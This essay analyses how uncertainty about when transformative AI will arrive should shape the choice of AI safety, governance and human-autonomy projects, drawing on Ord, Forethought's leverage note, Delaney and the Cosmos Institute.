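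The rule also gives a remote possibility as much influence as a near certainty. If the funder gives arrival in two years a 70% chance, ten years 29% and twenty years 1%, minimax regret still selects the deliberation tool, although its expected value is about 4.6 and the safety tool's is about 8.2. The choice between these two can also depend on a third option that the funder would never choose, which is hard to justify. An emergency campaign worth 15 if transformative AI arrives in two years, and nothing otherwise, would have a largest regret of 12, so the funder would reject it. But adding it to the list raises the deliberation tool's largest regret to 11, so the funder would switch to the safety tool, whose largest regret is 10.

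Regret in the everyday sense distorts planning in a different way. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact as a common mistake. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, so they avoid slow projects. Savage's rule at least counts regret in both directions. In the example, the funder loses 10 by choosing education if AI arrives in two years, and also loses 10 by choosing the safety tool if AI arrives in twenty. People who dread only the first loss will favour quick projects more than the payoffs justify.

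### Ord's case for broad timelines

Most decisions do need probabilities for the arrival date, and Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* (March 2026) that nearly everyone should spread them widely. Well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and anyone who makes a narrow forecast must be confident that most of them are wrong. Many of these people are also unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo was known for short timelines, yet his forecast at the time for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

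Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

A wide range of forecast arrival dates can hide very different reasons for a late arrival. Transformative AI might take until 2060 because the technical problems are hard, because governments agree to stop, or because a war destroys the chip factories. A programme to train alignment researchers would be very valuable if the technical problems are hard, but perhaps not if a war destroys the factories. A planner who uses only the date therefore has to average over these cases to estimate the programme's value.

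Ord warns officials against taking this much uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date suits them. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which he thinks is unlikely to happen until transformative AI is almost here. He recommends *hedging* against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared if AI arrived early. He thinks governments do far too little of this, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on an early date.

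Hedging in this sense need not conflict with maximising expected value. If a year of safety work does more good when the world is unprepared (that is, has more *leverage*), the values in the early column are higher, and a planner maximising expected value will already put more money into preparing for early arrival. A planner who includes this in the values and then adds a further margin for hedging counts the same reason twice, unless the margin reflects a separate wish to avoid the worst outcomes.

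Ord's best example is his decision about whether to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. He had thought it was too late because transformative AI might come first, but he now thinks he overrated that argument. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for readers to absorb it. *Broad timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore has about an 80% chance of having its effect in time, so it keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it.

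The same calculation works for any slow project. If the chance of being too late is *q*, and the alternative is a quick project that pays off almost at once, the slow project must be more than 1/(1 − *q*) times as valuable when it arrives in time to be the better choice. Ord's figure for the chance of being too late is one in five, so a book has to be more than 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative. At 50% it has to be more than twice as good, and at 80% more than five times. Ord gave his figure before METR published its report in November, and readers who have shortened their timelines since then would need a higher one. The argument for the book therefore depends on a forecast, but a book several times better than anything else its author could do would be worth writing under a wide range of forecasts.

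Slow projects can be that much better. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also remembers meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and having to ask what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Both examples illustrate growth well, but Ord picked them after they had succeeded. Many organisations close within a few years and many books sell a few hundred copies, and anyone estimating the value of a new one has to average over those as well.

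The 80% figure is also generous, because it treats a book that appears a month before transformative AI as if it had appeared ten years before. Ord mentions another factor that favours quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, which gives direct work now an advantage that sometimes outweighs the risk of being too late. His rough guess is that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. In the other half of cases, the person should switch to something faster.

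Later dates also change which plans make sense, even among those that would finish in time. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies could be different, China could be ahead in chips, and unemployment caused by AI could have made the public much keener on regulation. A plan built around today's companies and politicians would then lose much of its value. In the interview with Wiblin, he says there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important thing to do if transformative AI is ten years away.

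### Should each person hedge, or only the field?

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also describes a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. The town can do both, but a single resident with one free evening a week will probably have to pick one.

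Some people in AI governance conclude that individuals and small organisations should plan for a single date, while large funders should plan for several. They argue that working out the best plan for a whole distribution of dates takes too much effort for one person, whereas a deadline such as 2030 lets them think concretely about which companies will matter and who will be in government. A large foundation has the staff and money to cover several dates.

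Planning for only the most likely arrival date can sacrifice little value. Suppose someone choosing among the three projects assigns a 35% chance to transformative AI arriving in two years, 40% to ten years and 25% to twenty years. Planning for ten years means choosing the deliberation tool, which has an expected value of 5.05 across the three dates, compared with 5.6 for the safety tool. The loss is about 10%, so a more careful analysis may well not be worth the effort.

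The loss can be much larger for the field as a whole. If everyone shares a forecast and plans for its most likely date, nobody prepares for the others. In March, Kokotajlo thought expert-level AI was most likely to arrive during the next US presidential term, with a probability of 35%. If everyone in the field had planned for that term, the field would have had a 65% chance, by his estimate, of being unprepared.

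Ord divides the labour differently. In Wiblin's summary, Ord thinks somebody should be working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals need not cover them all. People who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first. This seems the better rule because people would choose according to what they are unusually able to do, so two people with the same timelines could both be right to work towards different dates.

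Funders have a reason to support several projects even if they care only about expected value. By the first adviser's totals, the funder's first team should build the safety tool, which adds 6.6. If a second team on any project adds half as much as the first, a second safety team would add 3.3, so the next team should build the deliberation tool, which adds 4.8. The third team should join the safety tool, and the fourth should start the education programme, which adds 3.0. The funder then pays for all three projects without any special concern for avoiding regret. If a second team added as much as the first, the whole budget should go to the safety tool.

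A commenter on *Broad timelines* agrees that people should spread their probabilities widely but thinks most of them should still focus on short timelines. One reason is that the commenter considers early dates quite likely, giving about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Ord gives only a 20% chance within five years, though for a different milestone, transformative AI. The commenter also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon.

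In the example, this would mean the safety tool's later values are too low. If they were 6 and 7 instead of 4 and 2, the safety tool would win under all three advisers' forecasts, although only narrowly under the last (6.9 to 6.8). It still would not be best on every timeline, because the education programme would be worth more if AI took twenty years. The argument therefore depends as much on the claim about transfer as on the forecast. The commenter offers this empirical claim as an expectation, without data. Ord's picture of 2035 gives reason to doubt the claim for work that depends on today's companies or politicians, but less reason to doubt it for work such as developing a better method of testing whether a model is deceptive.

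Planning for one date is also riskier when a mistake would harm other people. A researcher who spends two years on a tool that turns out to be unnecessary mostly wastes their own time. A campaigner who tells the public that disaster is certain by 2028 could damage the credibility of everyone who works on AI risk if nothing has happened by 2029. Ord asks people to be less willing to make statements that would discredit the field if AI took longer. In the example, such statements have a negative value in the later columns, which a campaigner who plans only for 2028 ignores.

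### Is "within your lifetime" enough?

Another argument holds that it doesn't matter whether superintelligence arrives in five years or in twenty, as long as it arrives within one's lifetime. Its premises are that nobody knows how to build something smarter than humans without endangering everyone, and that people can begin research on the problem today.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI is too far away to worry about. A 25-year-old who expects superintelligence around 2050 has almost as much personal reason to care about it as one who expects it in 2030. If some research would reduce the danger whichever date is right, the 25-year-old can support it without deciding between them.

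But a lifetime is a range of dates, so the argument still needs a forecast. It requires a high probability of arrival before, say, 2080, or much earlier for someone who is already 75. People can remove this deadline by including the lifetimes of their grandchildren, or of everyone who will ever live, but then they can no longer claim that the problem is close enough to need attention now. If superintelligence were certain to arrive no earlier than 2150, it might be better to wait until researchers knew what kind of system they had to make safe.

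The argument is even less useful for choosing what to do. All three dates in the funder's example fall within the expected lifetime of most people under 50, yet the best project is different for each. Real proposals also depend on the date. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred route, making people more intelligent first, might be feasible if superintelligence is forty years away but hardly if it is five. A 25-year-old can expect to be alive at both dates.

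## Does effort achieve more if transformative AI comes soon or late?

The funder's table used invented values. To fill in such a table for real projects, a planner has to estimate *leverage*, the difference a unit of effort makes given a particular arrival date. High leverage can justify planning for a less likely date. Suppose a researcher gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 60% chance of arriving around 2035. If a year of her work would do four times as much good with a 2027 arrival, she should plan for 2027, because 0.2 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 1.

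Many people in AI safety believe that their work has the most leverage if transformative AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, is the fullest examination of that belief. They accept several of the arguments for it but think people have overlooked arguments that leverage is higher if transformative AI comes later.

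### The case for short timelines

If transformative AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work will matter more because of diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of a field's total effort adds the same benefit. An extra person-year then adds ten times as much to a field that will have done 1,000 person-years of work when AI arrives as to one that will have done 10,000. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should work early and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive and more people will probably work on it later.

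A reader of Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) doubted this reasoning, arguing that anyone who solves the easy problems now leaves only hard ones for later researchers, so the early worker's advantage should cancel out. It does cancel out if AI arrives late enough for those researchers to do their work. If AI arrives sooner, the easy problems would have gone unsolved without the early worker.

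Planning for a near date is also easier because today's companies, methods and politicians will probably still matter then. Many AI safety researchers work for the leading companies or collaborate with them, so those companies are more likely to adopt a new safety method or take an unusual concern seriously. Forethought expects this influence to shrink if governments take over AI development, and to shrink further if the leading projects move to China.

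Taylor and MacAskill think AI systems are more likely to seize control if transformative AI arrives early, but a higher risk does not always mean that people can do more to reduce it. Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that people who think catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines, and should concentrate on those. By contrast, he argues, people who think catastrophe is very likely should expect most futures in which humanity survives to have long timelines, and may do better to improve the odds of survival on those timelines.

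A simple model shows why both can be right. Suppose a project doubles the odds of avoiding a takeover. If the chance of avoiding one is 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. If the chance is 1%, it rises only to about 2%, and if it is 99%, it rises by only half a percentage point. An optimist might give an 80% chance of avoiding takeover on short timelines and 99% on long ones. The project then adds about nine points on short timelines and half a point on long ones. A pessimist might give 1% on short timelines and 30% on long ones, so the project adds one point on short timelines and 16 on long ones. The optimist should therefore plan for short timelines and the pessimist for long ones, even though both think early arrival is more dangerous.

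In Multiplier, Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, tries to quantify the advantage of short timelines. He starts with Greenblatt's shares of decision importance, then multiplies the share before 2029 by three and the share after 2036 by one third to allow for leverage. After he rescales the shares to total 100%, the share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, while the share for 2029–2032 falls from 25% to 24%, the share for 2033–2036 from 20% to 19%, and the share after 2036 from 40% to 13%.

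These weights reverse the earlier conclusion about the master's degree. The graduate misses the period before 2029 and works 40% more effectively in the next two, which gives 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60. Someone who starts work at once gets 44 + 24 + 19 = 87. Levin warns that his multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But they could be far off without changing his conclusion. With Greenblatt's shares unchanged, starting work at once is better whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036.

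### The case for longer timelines

With more time, the people who want to make AI safe can build up more money, staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year and thinks this could continue. At those rates, its resources would multiply by two to six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and by six to 55 over eighteen years, although few movements grow by 25% a year for that long.

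Resources can also disappear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* put the growth of effective altruism funding from 2015 to 2021 at roughly 37% a year, and listed the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an important funder. FTX collapsed in November 2022. In a footnote to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of their note, Taylor and MacAskill remove $16.5 billion of FTX money from the total, which lowers the growth rate to 24%. Growth has since resumed for at least one funder. According to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, Coefficient Giving now gives more than a billion dollars a year across all its causes and expects that to rise by half in each of two successive years.

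But growth alone does not increase a donor's influence. If a donor's savings and the whole field's budget both triple by 2035, the donor has three times as much to give, but each dollar does a third as much good on the assumption used above, so the donor's total influence stays the same. Waiting increases it only if the donor's resources grow faster than the field's, or if growth in the field's budget reduces the value of each extra dollar by less than assumed here.

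Better understanding is harder to cancel out. Researchers have analysed some dangers in depth only in the last few years, including the use of AI to stage a coup and the gradual loss of human influence over an economy run by machines. With another decade, researchers might find much better ways to prevent them. Philosophy, cybersecurity and the design of institutions would also progress, perhaps with help from AI systems like today's.

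If transformative AI arrives later, change will probably also be slower. Three feedback loops could drive an intelligence explosion, through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The software loop runs fastest, and AI will probably automate it first. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, the explosion would start later and proceed more slowly. Institutions would then get more warning, and people could use AI systems they still controlled to work on the problems. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says that if five years' worth of progress happened in one year, the world could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise have led to regulation.

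But although slower change makes a good outcome more likely, it doesn't necessarily make any one person's work more valuable. If governments see the danger coming and spend heavily on it, an extra researcher in 2044 may have little to add.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Taylor and MacAskill compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI. Software drives most of the intelligence explosion, and capabilities rise so fast that one company or government might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate every rival. Most industries and governments have barely adopted AI, and there are no binding international agreements on it. The safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but doesn't have time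 to spend most of the money usefully.

By 2035, the United States will probably still lead in AI, but China might have overtaken it, especially if China can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leading companies. AI at least as capable as today's will have been spreading through society for years, bringing better tools for reasoning and faster science, but also more propaganda and a higher risk of engineered pandemics.

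In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and save, though it may struggle to use its money if the field is crowded or the important work is happening in China. Progress after automation is probably slowest in this scenario, so people might have a lot of human-level AI labour to use during the intelligence explosion.

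Some projects suit one timeline better than the other. Helping junior politicians who may hold high office in fifteen years, reaching out to high-school students, and building up AI safety research in China are all worth much more if transformative AI takes until 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if it arrives in 2027.

### Avoiding a takeover and improving what follows

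Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways to improve the long-term future. Let *s* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and *v* the value of the future if there is no takeover. They measure value on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future, so the expected value is *s × v*. A project can raise *s*, for instance by making it harder for a model to escape human control, or it can raise *v*, for instance by preventing a coup by people who control AI. With Δ meaning "the change in", the gains are

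*takeover impact = Δs × v*

*trajectory impact = s × Δv*

A project that does both has its trajectory impact multiplied by the new, higher value of *s*.

The gain from each project depends on a factor that the project doesn't change. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then controls the world, and making society wiser achieves little if AI systems seize control anyway. People who argue about leverage usually ask when they could reduce the risk most, which concerns only Δ*s*. Taylor and MacAskill's main contribution is to add that *v* may also depend on when transformative AI arrives.

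### How much is the future worth without a takeover?

The estimate of *v* assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable one. Such a future becomes very unlikely if fewer than 20 people gain control of almost all the world's resources, or if another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, kills everyone or badly damages civilisation. It also requires that enough people with power start with values that would lead them to the right conclusions after careful reflection. Those people must then reflect well, without locking in their views too early or falling for a false but compelling ideology, and strike good bargains with people whose values differ.

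Each author gave a probability for each condition, assuming that there is no takeover and that all the conditions above it in the table hold. The first product row shows the result of multiplying the printed probabilities, and the row below it shows the totals printed in the note.

| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
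| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |
| Total printed in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

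Two of the printed totals are wrong. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the ratio of her 2035 value to her 2045 value from the note's 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 total should be 0.042, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to about 1.62. The corrections bring the two ratios closer together but don't change how either author ranks the dates. Both value the future most if automation comes in 2035, Taylor by 31% over 2027 and MacAskill by 56%.

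Taylor bases the 76% in her first row on estimates for 2027. She gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it has one, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2045, she puts China's chance at 50% and the United States' at 35%, with a coup risk of 7%. Those numbers imply about 73%, not the 75% in the table, but using 73% would still give a total of about 0.15.

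According to the note, concentration of power is the main reason the future is worth less if AI arrives in 2027. But the top row accounts for little of the difference. Its change from 2027 to 2035 raises Taylor's total by 5% and MacAskill's by 8%, compared with 14% and 22% for the good values row and 10% and 21% for the reflection and bargaining row. The note's explanation fits these figures only if it also covers milder cases, such as control by 100 people, which Taylor and MacAskill both count under the values row.

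Taylor and MacAskill also disagree about what goes wrong after 2035. Taylor's total falls mostly because she fears that AI-made ideologies will corrupt people's values. MacAskill's falls mostly because he thinks good values are much less likely to have power if China leads. But he gives some weight to the possibility that state control of information would protect people from harmful ideas, which would count in favour of a future led by China.

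The assumption about near-best futures matters as much as any of the probabilities. Someone who would be satisfied with a future free of takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes can ignore the rows after the second. Taylor's totals then become 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71, and MacAskill's 0.79, 0.84 and 0.76. No date is worth 10% more than another, and *v* hardly affects which date to plan for.

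Taylor and MacAskill describe some of their numbers as guesses they cannot explain, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Small changes to the estimates in the table would alter the rankings. If Taylor raised each of her last two 2027 probabilities by eight points, 2027 would overtake 2035. If MacAskill raised his probability of good values in 2045 from 13.7% to 14.3%, his 2045 total would overtake his 2027 total. Before the exercise, both had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures. They changed their minds mainly because they had underrated how much more likely China is to lead at later dates.

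### Different advice for researchers and funders

If *v* is higher in 2035, a person needs a larger reduction in takeover risk to justify planning for 2027. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it in 2027 by 1.3 points using Taylor's numbers, or by about 1.6 points using MacAskill's.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today plausibly meet that threshold, so they should focus on short timelines, in which skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With slower change, funders might also be able to pay for thousands of AI systems that do research and remain under human control, which would absorb far more money than hiring people.

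The note doesn't estimate how much anyone could reduce takeover risk on each date, so half of the takeover calculation rests on judgement. Levin's threefold multiplier is a rough substitute for that estimate. Greenblatt's arguments for the multiplier are about reducing risk, so it should also be multiplied by the difference in *v*, which lowers the advantage of the earliest period from 3 to about 2.3 on Taylor's numbers and 1.9 on MacAskill's. If the multiplier is anywhere near right, researchers should still favour short timelines, although Levin's periods don't exactly match Forethought's scenarios.

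The passing of time has also changed the advice. When Forethought published the note in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. Several forecasters now think AI research is much more likely to be automated by then. But someone starting today has only about half as long to affect that scenario, so any project that needs more than a year has less leverage.

A funder planning for 2035 might still pay now to train researchers who will be most useful in ten years. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that funders should probably be spending more on AGI safety now. The shape of the forecast also affects when to give. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a donor whose forecast puts the highest probability on the earliest dates gives heavily at the start and then cuts back quickly, while one whose forecast rises to a later peak spreads gifts more evenly. The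 post also advises donors to recalculate before each gift, since every year without transformative AI changes the forecast.

For work that would make the future better if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for long timelines, around 2045. It thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, which makes *s* larger. It is unsure whether people could improve *v* more or less by then, because they would know more but have less influence over the leading projects. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2045. The same improvement in *v* is then worth 29% more in 2045, but that advantage would disappear if less influence made the improvement a quarter smaller. The recommendation is therefore strong only for someone who thinks the risk of takeover is large in 2027 and much smaller in 2045.

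### Delaney's 30th percentile

Delaney weighs many of the same considerations and thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are a bit stronger. He concludes that people should perhaps plan for the date by which they think transformative AI has a 30% chance of having arrived, which is earlier than their median estimate.

One of his reasons is that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. Suppose 100 researchers think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If they divide their time evenly between preparing for the two dates, they will have done 250 years of work on the early one after five years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they can all work on the later date, bringing its total to 750 years of work by year ten. To prepare equally for both, they would have to spend the first five years entirely on the early date.

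This assumes that work for the later date can wait, but Delaney points out that building a community takes many years and can't be rushed at the end. The same may be true of some international agreements. Also, many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Advocates of regulation who expect the Trump administration to ignore them may have better prospects under a later administration.

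The rule gives different dates for different forecasts. Linear interpolation between published probabilities puts the 30th percentile around 2028 for Scott Alexander and around 2033 for Ord. Delaney accepts that the rule is very simplistic compared with a full expected-value calculation. Like Ord, he thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

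Nobody seems to have measured how the field now divides its effort across timelines. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suspects that the field badly neglects medium and long timelines, whereas Levin is not sure that the current division is far from the one his leverage weights imply. The missing data matters for every estimate above, because leverage depends on how much other people are already doing.

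### Ord on early and late work

Some of the disagreement comes from treating all kinds of work alike. In his 2014 essay, Ord asks when people should do each kind of work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). His main reason to delay is *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to prevent it. A researcher who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may find that AI takes a different form, that another risk was more serious, or that industry would have solved the problem anyway.

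Other effects favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it continues, so it should set its course early. People who improve their skills early, and organisations that become more efficient early, benefit for longer. Early work can also bring in more workers and money, which then bring in more still. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement at the start could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to proceed in stages, each depending on the last, but he is least certain how much this matters.

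Narrow projects suffer most from the difficulty of foreseeing distant dangers. Money, political influence and a large body of supporters remain useful even if the danger turns out differently than expected, because people can redirect them. Ord therefore advises building general capacity and choosing a direction first, and leaving most work on specific dangers until they are closer. He thinks specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on capacity or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

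Some readers objected that people join a field because its research is interesting, and that researchers learn things from concrete work that they could never learn from planning. Ord had already allowed for much of this. He supports early research that shows whether a risk is credible, helps choose a direction or attracts serious academics. His advice is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's preference for early work, which holds only when all else is equal and so doesn't apply to projects that depend on details nobody can yet know.

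Ord's essay assumed that AI was a long way off. Surveyed experts at the time gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI, 25 to 35 years away. Ord expected the best career advice to change over those decades, from movement building or setting direction, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. How far along that sequence people should be today depends on when AI arrives. If AI automates its own research in 2027, specialists should work on the systems that companies are building now, but if this takes until 2045, training people may achieve more.

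A movement growing 25% a year takes about ten years to become ten times larger, and one growing 10% a year takes about 24. Neither can achieve Ord's tenfold gain by the end of 2027, but both could come close to it or exceed it by 2050.

### What this means for a project that claims to suit every timeline

A project's value can depend on when transformative AI arrives even if its practical effect does not. Suppose a monitoring tool cuts takeover risk by one percentage point whenever AI arrives. Taylor's corrected totals give it a value of 0.0021 for arrival in 2027, 0.0027 for 2035 and 0.0016 for 2045. The tool is worthwhile on all three dates if it does no harm elsewhere and costs little enough, but it could still be worth less than a researcher training programme that achieves almost nothing by 2027 and a great deal by 2045.

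*Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong project, and that a project affected by every small change is probably too fragile to be worth doing. This is right about small changes, since moving a median forecast by six months should rarely end a project that is several times better than the alternatives. But the leverage estimates in this debate involve much larger differences. Levin gives the earliest period nine times the weight of the latest, and Ord allows for tenfold differences in either direction. A project would have to be far better than its alternatives to always remain the best choice despite such differences.

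A reader of Delaney's post suggested making a table like the funder's for real projects, with a rough rating of leverage in each cell. A project that rated high in every column would appeal to anyone unsure when transformative AI will arrive, even if it didn't have the highest rating in any column.

Among Delaney's examples, work on US government policy comes closest to such a project, since he thinks it matters on nearly all timelines. But the arrival date still changes what people should do. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 has to persuade the officials who hold power now, while someone who expects it in 2045 could help a city councillor who might one day become a senator.

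## Can work on human autonomy, judgement and truth-seeking do without a forecast?

*Human-centred goods* are things that matter to people living with AI, such as autonomy, sound judgement, truth-seeking and self-government. Work that protects them has a stronger case than most AI safety work for not depending on a forecast. Thinking carefully about a job change is useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060, whereas a plan to secure one company's next model is useful only if that company still matters. The strongest case for doing this work without a forecast combines a philosophical argument, evidence that AI already affects its users, and the observation that people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive often want the same policies.

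### The Cosmos Institute's argument

The philosophical argument comes from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded to promote human flourishing in the age of AI. It is committed to autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation, and disagrees both with people who want to pause AI and with those who treat technological progress as an end in itself. It funds prototypes, runs fellowships and seminars, and set up a laboratory at Oxford to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software.

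In a Q&A for the Cosmos Institute, a reader asked McCord why anyone who doesn't already share these values should accept them, given that China's AI strategy is also coherent and philosophical. McCord answered that a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which means reflecting on it, evaluating it and taking it on as their own. He calls the capacity to do this autonomy. Confucians, Christians and Marxists therefore all depend on autonomy. So do utilitarians, who would let total welfare override any individual's judgement, because people become utilitarians only by judging for themselves that utilitarianism is right.

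A critic could reply that this makes autonomy only a means to other goods. McCord thinks that view is unstable, because the other goods become moral goods for a person only if the person can adopt them as their own. He admits that some traditions are harder to fit in. In Ash'ari theology, a school of Islamic thought, God's command makes an act right, and human reason does not independently discover what is right. McCord answers that freely choosing to submit is quite different from never having had the choice.

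McCord favours truth-seeking and decentralisation because he thinks both help people correct mistakes. A society that suppresses criticism can be consistent and still have no way of finding out that it is wrong. Because nobody is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone, he wants people to be free to try things, get them wrong and leave, so that no single mistake affects everybody. He calls his view that closed systems are dangerously brittle "a bet, not a proof", and says he would take seriously any evidence that decentralisation leads to worse results.

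Another reader asked what humanity's purpose would be after superintelligence. McCord doesn't think it would change. In his view, people are here to exercise judgement, form character, build institutions, love particular people and deliberate about the good. A more powerful machine would not take over a parent's obligations to a child, for example. If he is right, a project that helps people do these things will not go out of date as machines improve.

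None of these premises includes a date, which is the argument's great strength. The argument shows that people need some autonomy to hold a moral commitment, but not how much they need or how much any project would add, which a funder needs to know. Someone who lets a chatbot choose restaurants, for example, can still be a devout Buddhist. The claim about purpose also assumes that people will still have enough freedom to pursue their purpose after superintelligence arrives. McCord does not take this for granted, and would trust very capable systems only as far as people can question, correct and refuse them. The value of his work after superintelligence therefore depends on the chance that someone secures those conditions, just as any improvement to the future counts only if there is no AI takeover.

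The institute's rejection of a pause depends more clearly on a belief about dates. In its founding statement, the institute calls a pause impossible in an open society and also unwise, and asks readers to imagine that humanity had paused before Darwin or Einstein. This comparison works only if a pause would do more harm than it prevents. Someone who expects AI systems to seize control in 2027 will reject it, while someone who doesn't expect that before 2060 may find it persuasive.

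### Does using AI weaken people's judgement?

The argument about moral commitment applies to AI only once the Cosmos Institute adds a psychological claim, that people lose the capacity to choose if they don't use it. The institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* traces this claim to Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited New England in 1831. He found townspeople founding schools, building bridges and organising fire brigades without asking permission, while in France people waited for officials to approve. He concluded that people get better at making decisions by making their own, and gradually lose the ability if they depend on others for every choice. John Stuart Mill likewise compared autonomy to physical strength, which grows with exercise.

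The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency. People have agency if they can carry out their choices, but autonomy only if they formed their aims through their own reflection. Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, describes a friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat and what to write to women on dating apps. The advice is good, and the restaurants are better than those the friend finds alone. Bi, who runs Cosmos with McCord, worries about what happens to a person who hands over every decision.

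Researchers have begun to test parts of this claim. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In each, one group began a set of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning, while a control group worked without AI throughout. The table compares the groups on the last three problems, when neither had AI.

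| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The results depend heavily on the pretest. In the original fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. When the researchers instead used a pretest that everyone took without help, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

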